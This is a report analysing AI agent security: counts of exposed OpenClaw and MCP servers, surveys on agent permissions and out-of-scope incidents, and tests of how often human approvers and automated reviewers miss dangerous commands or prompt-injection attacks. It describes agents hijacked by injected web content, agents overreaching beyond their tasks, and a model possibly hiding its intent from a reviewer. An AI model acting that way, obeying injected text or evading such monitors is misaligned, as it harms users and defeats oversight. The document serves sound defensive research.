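### Where the figures of 250,000 and 500,000 come from

The figure of 250,000 exposed OpenClaw instances comes from an anonymous website, the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) gives the site's total as 250,586, and the blog post *250,000 AI Agent Instances Exposed on the Internet* (2026) repeated the number in March. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) later reported 605,904 instances on the same site, including 345,097 in China. The site also advertises Vivgrid, a commercial product for running agents securely. None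 of these accounts explains how the site finds an instance, confirms it or removes it once it goes offline.

The security vendor Penligent cites a claim by the outlet Hackmag that the count on SecurityScorecard's separate dashboard rose from 135,000 to more than 220,000. Any report of 500,000 instances may come from the watchboard, whose total must have passed that number before reaching 605,904. All the figures above 135,000 remain unconfirmed.

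### Why the counts differ

A single address can host several copies of OpenClaw on different ports. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, about 1.4 per address, and Techzine adds that only 23,505 of them had an active control panel. Neither count exactly matches the number of users, because one person may run several agents and a company may share one among its staff.

Scanners also differ in how long they keep a record. Suppose 10,000 instances are online every day, and each night owners shut down 1,000 and start 1,000 new ones elsewhere. A daily scan would always find 10,000, but a list that never deletes an entry would reach 39,000 after 30 days. Cruz reports the two counts separately, and his figure of over 30,000 is cumulative. AI Insight Log notes that the watchboard lists an "activity state" for each record, which suggests it may include instances no longer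 online, although the site describes its entries as active.

On 12 February, a Shodan search for OpenClaw returned 4,765 results, while SecurityScorecard reported over 135,000, about 28 times as many. Shodan's count is probably lower because its search is narrower. According to CyberDesserts, the search matches text that a service returns about itself, whereas Censys and SecurityScorecard also recognise OpenClaw from other features of its replies.

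A scan can overcount OpenClaw agents by including convincing honeypots, which are machines that security researchers set up to imitate a vulnerable service and attract attackers. Tunnels lower the count because they let owners reach an agent without exposing it directly. Censys says many owners reportedly use Cloudflare Tunnels, and that nobody has published reliable figures on how many do.

### Reachable, unauthenticated, vulnerable or compromised

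An instance is reachable if a stranger can load its control panel, and unauthenticated if the stranger can also use it without a password or token. Censys found 21,639 reachable instances, but most required a token, so it would be wrong to call them all "unsecured". None of the large OpenClaw scans reported how many instances were unauthenticated. Weak passwords blur the distinction, since anyone who tries guessing can get into a panel whose password is "a".

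Mynavi News reports that O'Reilly obtained an Anthropic key, Telegram and Slack credentials, and conversation histories through an unauthenticated panel. MITRE (2026), which maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, appears to describe the same research. It says the researcher found hundreds of exposed panels on 25 January. He took credentials from a configuration file and used the chat window to make an agent run its skills, which gave him full control of the container the agent ran in.

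Vulnerable instances have a known software flaw, whether or not they require a password. Of the 40,214 instances SecurityScorecard found, 12,812 (32 per cent) had flaws through which an attacker could run programs on the host machine. The company's blog post puts the share at 35.4 per cent, which matches the later figures of 15,200 out of 42,900 addresses that Penligent cites from the same research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* says 63 per cent were vulnerable. The article does not explain what else this higher figure includes, but it may be instances with less serious flaws.

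Scans can also miss vulnerable agents. One of these flaws let an attacker steal an owner's token and control her agent if she clicked a malicious link. This worked even on agents that accepted connections only from the owner's own machine, which would not appear in any of the counts. Steinberger's project fixed the flaw in a version dated 29 January, but owners who didn't update were still at risk.

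An instance is compromised when an attacker has taken it over. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, and Infosecurity Magazine treats this as a sign that attackers were already taking advantage of them. But an old breach at the same address doesn't show that anyone has controlled the agent, because cloud companies reassign addresses and the breach may have involved a previous customer's machine.

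There is good evidence that attackers were trying to exploit exposed agents. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot on port 18789, which received its first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, while the more skilled ones bypassed the model and sent commands straight to the gateway. On 31 March, according to CyberDesserts, 9,993 addresses were probing that port across the internet, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software also uses the port, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

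### Scans of MCP servers

Most early MCP servers ran on the user's own machine, and the first version of the protocol, released in November 2024, did not require a login. Developers then began running servers on the web so that agents anywhere could use them. A March 2025 revision of the protocol introduced OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

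Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for remote MCP servers with Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They sent each candidate the opening message of an MCP session and kept those that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of the confirmed servers by hand and found one mistake, so the count is probably sound.

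In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) combined 11 sources, including scan engines, software registries, directories of MCP servers and public logs of web certificates. He ran the search four times between 15 and 24 July and confirmed candidates with a similar opening message. He then ran automated attacks, limited to harmless tests, on many of the servers and checked the most serious results by hand.

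| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 28,715 | up to 4,110 per run |
| Confirmed servers | 7,973 | 640 over four runs |
| Tools open without any login | 40.55% | 22.8% (106 of 464 on 21 July) |
| No OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% of those audited |
| Servers tested for flaws | 119 | 414 |
| Flaws found | 325 | 68 reported to developers |

The share of servers without OAuth is a poor measure of how many are open to strangers, because a server may require an API key or token instead. Padilla at one point describes 91.8 per cent of servers as "unauthenticated", but he counted far fewer that required no credentials at all. His sample also leaves out servers that require a login before the opening message, which probably include many of the better protected ones. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 40.55 per cent is the better estimate of servers whose tools anyone could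 use, because their sample is larger and they separated the types of login.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open MCP servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, which may have nothing worth stealing. But one was a company's internal customer database, put online without a login by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

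Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers in depth and found at least one flaw in the OAuth login of every one. In 96.6 per cent, the problem involved automatic registration, which lets a new agent program sign up with a server without prior approval. An attacker may be able to register their own program, send a victim a login link, and receive the code that gives access to the victim's account. The 119 servers are under 5 per cent of the 2,428 with OAuth. The researchers tested only servers with automatic registration, and excluded 316 of those because company access controls kept them out. The result shows that such flaws are common among servers open to new programs, but it doesn't establish how common they are across all servers with OAuth.

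Padilla found different flaws because he also tested the tools behind the login. One server inserted a user's search text directly into a database command, so an attacker could change the command. Another would fetch any web address, and his tests indicated that it could reach the internal address where cloud machines get their credentials. He also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring a login. He identified these mainly from their names and descriptions and sent only harmless test commands, so some may do less than their descriptions suggest. One server can offer many tools, so the 687 could belong to far fewer servers.

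When he repeated his scan three days later, 193 of the 464 servers he had confirmed on 21 July (41.6 per cent) no longer answered. Some may only have been slow to reply, but many were probably short-lived tests, temporary previews or developers' laptops. The servers he rated most dangerous lasted longer, and 9 of those 41 had stopped answering. His scans can't be used to measure growth. Confirmed servers more than tripled between 18 and 21 July while the number of candidates rose by only 13 per cent, which suggests that the increase came more from changes in his search than from new servers.

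### Agents that scanners cannot reach

Scans are good evidence of careless deployment. The exact total is uncertain, but tens of thousands of people put a powerful agent where strangers could find it, and at least some left it without a working login. Scans found these instances faster than any survey or company log would have, and many owners probably didn't know their agents were exposed.

Internet scans mostly can't detect what an agent is permitted to do. A scanner that finds a locked OpenClaw panel can't determine whether the agent behind it can read one calendar or a whole company's email, or whether it asks before running a shell command. CyberDesserts points out that closing port 18789 removes an agent from the count without reducing its access. Claude Code and Codex normally run in a terminal or editor without accepting outside connections, so scans reveal almost nothing about their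 users' permission settings. Scans reveal just as little about the permissions of MCP servers on private machines, which Padilla thinks may be the majority of MCP servers.

Scans also cannot measure how many people use an agent, so a rising count of exposed instances does not show whether a larger share of users are exposing theirs. Suppose 20,000 of 200,000 OpenClaw instances were exposed in January and 60,000 of 1.2 million in March. The number exposed would have tripled, while the share exposed would have fallen from 10 to 5 per cent.

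## What surveys of organisations report

Consultancies, government agencies and security vendors have asked organisations how widely they use agents and what they allow the agents to do. Most asked only once, but McKinsey and the US Census Bureau have repeated their questions, so their results can show change over time.

### Agents at large companies and AI at all companies

In McKinsey's annual survey, conducted in May and June 2026, 40 per cent of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said their company was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22 per cent.

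Scaling is the stage after experimenting and piloting. The share of large companies with no agents fell only from 30 to 27 per cent, so most of the growth came from companies that had already been trying agents. The large-company group had 595 respondents in 2026, so a 13-point rise is unlikely to be chance. In a footnote to their results on jobs, Tinkoff and colleagues add that the 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern as the full sample.

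A company counts as scaling agents if a single department does so, and respondents decide for themselves what scaling means. Even in IT, where agents are most common, only 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling them. The result doesn't measure permissions, since a company can give thousands of staff an agent that can only search documents.

The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI of any kind in the past two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. Over that period, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees, and between 20 and 23 per cent of all businesses expected to be using AI within the next six months.

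Earlier figures aren't directly comparable, because the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services" until November 2025 and then widened the question to any business function. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), adoption under the old wording was roughly 9 per cent in mid-2025. Joining the two series makes AI use appear to double within months, and Poleg, who charts the data, warns against attributing the whole jump to growth.

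McKinsey also asks about AI of any kind, and 89 per cent of its respondents said their organisation used it regularly in at least one function, over four times the Census Bureau's figure for a similar question. Company size explains part of the difference. The Census Bureau surveys employers of all sizes, and finds that 37 per cent of those with at least 250 staff use AI. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, shows that the share of firms using AI rises from 18 per cent to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. By contrast, 36 per cent of McKinsey's respondents work for companies with revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and McKinsey weights its answers by each country's share of world GDP.

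The rest of the gap probably comes from who answers the surveys. People with an interest in AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it, and most of McKinsey's respondents are executives or senior managers. Staff can also use AI that their employer doesn't report. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent used generative AI for work.

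Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, found MCP-related infrastructure in 16.7 per cent of its customers' environments in January 2026 and 22 per cent in August, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. That is a rise of about a third in seven months, and it doesn't rely on survey answers, although Salt's customers may have changed in the meantime. Salt also surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and 54 per cent had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised or misconfigured MCP server in the past year. That share is surprisingly high, given that Salt found MCP infrastructure of any kind at only 22 per cent of customers. The two groups differ and Salt's software may miss servers on laptops, but some of the gap is due to respondents who only suspected a problem server, as just 33 per cent had found one.

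### What companies let agents decide

Illumio, which sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that 70 per cent now let AI decide and act in cases that needed a person's approval a year earlier. This is the most direct survey evidence that autonomy has grown, but it relies on respondents remembering last year's rules. Respondents could also answer yes because of a single newly automated action, even if their company had tightened its other approval rules. A company that lets an agent reset passwords therefore counts the same as one that lets it reconfigure live systems. Only about three in ten would let an agent change a production environment or run a security investigation with nobody checking.

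EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) describes a survey that the consultancy ran with Oxford Economics in July and August. Of 1,754 senior business and government leaders at organisations that use agents, 41 per cent said they let agents "make or approve material business decisions". The release gives no threshold for "material". Its examples include initiating financial transactions, which 21 per cent allow, and signing and executing contracts, which 19 per cent allow. The transactions could range from a $20 refund to a $2 million payment, and a person may still have to release the money after an agent initiates one.

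The leaders EY surveyed appear to trust agents to do more than they currently allow. About a third would trust an agent to act on a financial transaction without prior human approval, but only a fifth let agents initiate one. The first figure is an estimate based on the rates EY gives for two groups of respondents.

The largest of these surveys is also the least specific about agents. The research firm Vanson Bourne, working for the consultancy Avanade, asked 3,600 business decision-makers about five kinds of AI. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that, depending on the kind, 54 to 59 per cent said it could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The five kinds include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, in which software repeats a fixed office routine, such as copying invoice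 data between systems. Companies have run such routines unattended for years. Conversational AI and virtual agents had the highest share, at 59 per cent, but this was only three points above process automation, so the survey gives little evidence that companies treat agents differently from older software.

Security teams report much less autonomy in their own work. In a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, 14 per cent of security professionals let AI act independently in their operations centre, and 70 per cent let it act only with human approval. Requiring approval may limit the AI less than it appears to, because Claude Code's users rarely refuse a permission prompt. Eighteen per cent of executives believed that their AI had high autonomy, a higher share than among other staff, so EY's survey of senior leaders may overstate autonomy.

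### Inherited access and least privilege

An agent that works through an employee's account can usually reach whatever the employee can. If she moved from payroll to marketing and kept her old permissions, an agent she launches to draft a newsletter can also open salary records. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked 228 IT and security professionals about this inherited access. Aembit, which sells tools for managing software's access to other systems, sponsored the survey, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

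Just over half of respondents said agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for people or other systems, and nearly three-quarters said agents often get more access than they need. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 31 per cent of organisations let agents use a human user's identity and 43 per cent use shared or generic accounts, with many doing both. A shared account makes it harder to tell which agent took an action and to withdraw one agent's access without cutting off the others.

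In the same survey, 57 per cent of respondents were moderately or highly confident that their own organisation's agents had appropriate access. So at least three in ten were confident about their own agents while agreeing that agents often have too much access. They may be right about both, but more likely people see the problem more easily in other organisations.

A survey for the vendor Cequence Security found a sharper contrast. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 94 per cent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7 per cent applied least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires, and most of the rest relied on broad standing permissions. At least 61 per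 cent were therefore confident without applying least privilege. Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren’t Over-Provisioned* (2026) adds that 14 per cent let agents connect to outside tools through MCP without restriction.

AI agents can also keep their access after a task ends. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on a survey by Delinea, which sells identity security software. In the survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. A database login given to an agent for an afternoon's bug fix may therefore still work months later, for the agent or for anyone who steals it.

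These surveys describe excess access at a single point in time. An organisation whose agents had too much access in January may have had the same problem a year earlier, with fewer agents.

### Why incident rates run from 50 to 99 per cent

Vendors' estimates of how many organisations have had trouble with an agent vary by a factor of two:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
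| Salt Labs, from ITPro | over 380 security and technology professionals | a confirmed or suspected action that was not intended, expected or authorised, in the past 12 months | 49.8% |
| EMA, from Cequence Security | 202 leaders at organisations deploying or evaluating agents | an action outside the agent's intended scope, including near misses | 65% |
| EY | 1,754 leaders at organisations using agents | an issue or near miss that required intervention or remediation, in the past 12 months | 99% |

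Some of the variation between surveys comes from differences in who answered. Fourteen per cent of Salt's respondents had no agents in use. If none of them reported an incident, the incident rate among organisations with agents was about 58 per cent.

The figures depend heavily on how each survey defines an incident. The 65 per cent in Cequence's survey consists of 29 per cent who reported measurable impact, such as data exposure or financial loss, and 36 per cent who caught the problem before it did material harm. EY's 99 per cent also includes incorrect actions that a control blocked. EY therefore counts an incident when a company's filter stops a bad command, although a company without a filter may never notice the same command.

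EY gives enough detail to exclude most of the blocked actions. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action, 62 per cent of those with weaker controls and 77 per cent of those with stronger controls said they had stopped every one before it took effect. So at most 38 per cent of EY's organisations had an incorrect action take effect. That upper limit is 9 points above Cequence's 29 per cent, compared with the 34-point gap between 99 and 65, even though an action can take effect without causing measurable harm. Salt's result can't be narrowed this way because ITPro doesn't separate confirmed cases from suspected ones.

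Other surveys use still wider definitions. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of 600 security chiefs surveyed by the vendor Trellix linked an agent "or other autonomous system" to an insider incident. On average, though, AI accounted for 28 per cent of insider incidents, and employees and other trusted users caused the rest. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that 98 per cent of more than 800 decision-makers had "disruptive" incidents, but it doesn't define "disruptive".

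Comparing such results can suggest a false trend in either direction. TechRadar's *Love and hate* reports a 2025 survey by the vendor SailPoint in which eight in ten organisations said their agents had taken unintended actions. Next to Salt's 49.8 per cent in 2026, that looks like a large fall, and next to EY's 99 per cent it looks like a rise. The share of organisations reporting incidents can also rise steeply because they run more agents, even if no agent gains permissions. If each agent had a 2 per cent chance of acting out of scope in a year, an organisation with ten agents would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one incident, and an organisation with fifty would have a 64 per cent chance.

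### How many steps before a person intervenes

People who build agents describe tighter limits than the vendor surveys suggest. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or a pilot. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 per cent said at most ten, and 47 per cent said fewer than five.

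Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the sequence of tasks in advance. An agent that prepares requests for insurance approval, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order. Another agent investigates faults in a live system and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to alter the system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with rigorous automated checks.

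One team gave its agent the same access as the person using it and considered this a safeguard. In its survey, the Cloud Security Alliance treats such inherited access as a weakness. Inherited access does restrict an agent more than a shared account that can open everything, but it protects much less when the user is an administrator.

An agent can approve a refund in three steps, so the low step counts don't contradict EY's finding on authority. "Intervention" is also ambiguous. Over 90 per cent of the deployed agents served human users, so some interventions may have been a user reading an answer and asking for something else. Pan and colleagues interpret the low counts as deliberate control, and their interviews support this, but the survey answers alone could also mean that the agents had short tasks.

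The study is old for this subject because its survey ran from late July to late October 2025, before the release of OpenClaw or Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers recruited through an agent conference, an online course and their own networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 points either side of the 68 per cent. The study's main advantage is that respondents described a system they had built, whereas the leaders EY surveyed described a whole organisation.

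### How far to trust a vendor's survey

The sponsors of these surveys usually sell a remedy for the problem the surveys report. Rubrik, which sells data recovery, supported the Economist Enterprise survey, whose release argues that disruption is unavoidable and notes that companies spend more on prevention than on recovery. Sponsorship doesn't mean that respondents gave false answers, and its influence is easier to see in the choice of questions and in the headlines. Cequence Security's headline said that 94 per cent of enterprises "trust" that their agents don't have excess access, omitting the words "at least somewhat" from the reported result.

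Many respondents also lack full visibility of what their agents do. In Illumio's survey, 84 per cent claimed visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. In a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, only 23 per cent claimed full visibility of their agents, and IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* notes that the survey report itself described this figure as probably too high. Forty-seven per cent of Cequence's respondents had no reliable inventory of agents. TechInformed notes that just over a third of that sample reported no out-of-scope action, but some of them can only have meant that nobody had noticed one.

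Leaders may know even less about what employees set up themselves. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 500 American technology executives reported that 52 per cent of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. The figure is their estimate of projects that their own procedures had missed. Delinea asked employees directly, and 76 per cent said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Some employees who had seen a tool access more data than expected never reported it.

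These blind spots lower the reported incident rates, while broad definitions and counting suspected cases raise them. Nobody can tell from the published results which effect is larger, so an average of the rates would be meaningless.

Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable, because the same people answered both questions at the same time. Admissions of weakness are also more credible than claims of control, because a security chief gains little by telling a pollster that she has no list of her company's agents, unless she hopes the published result will help her get a bigger budget. The surveys are therefore good evidence that many large organisations gave agents consequential powers before they could reliably limit or trace them, but poor evidence of how fast this happened. Even Illumio's survey, which asked about change, relied on respondents' memories of a year earlier.

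## What controlled tests show about human and automated review

Usage logs record how often people approve an agent's actions, but not how many of those approvals are mistakes. To measure the mistakes, researchers plant an action that a careful reviewer would refuse and record what the reviewer does. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic ran the largest such test.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

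Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

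| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5 per cent of those it missed, so some commands were probably hard for both to catch.

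The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue is only part of the problem, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

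Working developers may do better than these testers, who had no code, passwords or customers of their own to protect and may have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do real harm. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and developers at work have deadlines. It is also unclear how many of the testers write software for a living. Anthropic's text calls them "paid professional testers", while a chart from the same announcement, which Willison describes on his blog, calls them "paid developers".

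The 13.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands working developers would catch, but the gap is so large that auto mode would probably still catch more. Even if developers caught three times as many as the testers, they would catch only 41 per cent.

Auto mode's 89 per cent figure may not apply to ordinary work either. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful actions look normal and are wrong only because the user didn't want them.

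The rate of false alarms also matters, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent in this experiment. Anthropic measured that rate separately when it launched auto mode. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real requests from inside the company, so its high score clearly doesn't come from blocking everything.

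### Unrequested actions on a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of granting permission in a study of 113 people who don't work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

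One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
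| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when the agent made a request. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unrequested attempt to read it without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. They couldn't know in advance that the rule wouldn't interfere with the task, so it was reasonable to put off the decision.

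Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, the model that reviewed actions in this study could not block them. It could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the task needed, so a person approved every unrequested action that went ahead in this group. If the model had blocked all ten, no overreach would have happened, but the assistant would have failed to do three things that the user wanted. Yan fixed the model's decisions in advance and used the same ones for every participant, so the study tests the model on only 18 actions.

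Yan's participants blocked about 60 per cent of overreach when they approved every action, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. They saw 18 prompts written in plain language, seven of which should have been refused. Anthropic's testers faced one bad command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. People may well be more attentive when they regularly have to refuse requests.

Some of the approvals were also defensible. Thirty of the 34 people asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, this group blocked about two-thirds of the overreach. Other approvals are harder to explain as personal preference. In the group with user-written rules, participants were prompted 56 times about unrequested actions that they themselves had earlier said the assistant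 should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

The study was a simulation with no real money or data at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with user-written rules after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, user-written rules were reliably worse than approving every action, but not reliably worse than automated review. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how much a permission system protects them.

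### Why people say yes

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. Some chose more than one answer.

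People approved requests without much thought partly because of repetition and deadlines. One interviewee who had worried about permissions at first "stopped caring" after many similar requests, and a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful over time. One developer said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Others relied on a sandbox or on their experience with a particular agent.

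Ninety-eight per cent of these developers were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 77 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. If they do, they should catch more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. But Salerno and colleagues relied on what people said about themselves and recruited through their own contacts and social media, which may have drawn people with strong views on permissions.

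People can also misjudge a request they have read. In an experiment for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant would need for a task and then whether it could share that data. Some requests were for data the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78.2 per cent of the time. Even when they recognised that it was unnecessary, they refused only 62.5 per cent of the time.

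The sensitivity of the data also mattered. Participants withheld their social security number in 46 per cent of cases where the task required it, but shared the name of their chat workspace in 89 per cent of cases where it was irrelevant. The experiment used imaginary scenarios and warned people that the assistant might make mistakes, so they were probably more alert than usual. A developer whose agent asks to read a configuration file may likewise not know whether the bug fix depends on it.

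Wu and colleagues propose sparing users these decisions with a model that predicts what each user would choose. Their model was right 85.1 per cent of the time, but a correctly predicted choice may still be a bad one. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and a system that learns from them would repeat those lapses. Auto mode and Auto-review avoid part of this problem because they judge an action against a policy and the user's request rather than the user's past approvals.

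### How well the automated reviewers do

OpenAI ran its own tests of Auto-review before deploying it internally. The company's traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, meaning unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3 per cent of actions prompted by injected instructions, but that figure covers only attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data to an outside server. When OpenAI included other types of attack, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2 per cent.

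The 90.2 per cent figure is the better summary, although OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. The tests don't compare the reviewer with a person facing the same requests, and they leave out everything the agent does inside the sandbox, which Auto-review never checks. OpenAI adds that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that appears harmless.

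Synthetic cases may also be easier to catch than real ones. In the launch tests that BestHub describes, Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic cases but 17 per cent (nine) of 52 overeager actions that agents had really taken. With so few real actions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent, but the sample is still closer to what developers face than the larger synthetic ones.

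Anthropic then worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the tests included inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic made improvements that Apollo recommended. Anthropic reports that these improvements cut auto mode's miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent.

That total includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic, so Anthropic could prepare for them. On a separate set that Apollo kept secret, the improved version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12 per cent of the secret set, the improved version missed nearly 8 per cent, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from preparing for the attacks Anthropic had seen.

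Neither company reports whether the improved version blocked more harmless actions. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7 per cent figure is not an estimate for everyday use. Apollo's account gives no miss rates. The company hopes to run similar tests for other AI developers.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026 resisted prompt injection. Trajectory Labs did not share its 72 scenarios with Anthropic. It ran each one ten times, making 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

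| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

The zero result is little evidence of how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the bypass average covers the same three models, only about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and it cut successes against GPT-5.6 Sol from about 137 to 42, a reduction of more than two-thirds. These results are stronger evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks than that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's.

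The 720 failures also don't rule out occasional successes. If every attempt were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4 per cent. But ten attempts at the same scenario will often turn out alike, and if each set of ten is counted as one independent attempt, leaving 72, the limit rises to about 4 per cent. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, so it left out the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

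In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that content on a web page could still hijack Claude Code in auto mode, as The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that this attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so it doesn't contradict the commissioned result. Rehberger tried some versions of the attack only a handful of times, which is too few to estimate a success rate but enough to show that it isn't zero.

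### When a command looks harmless

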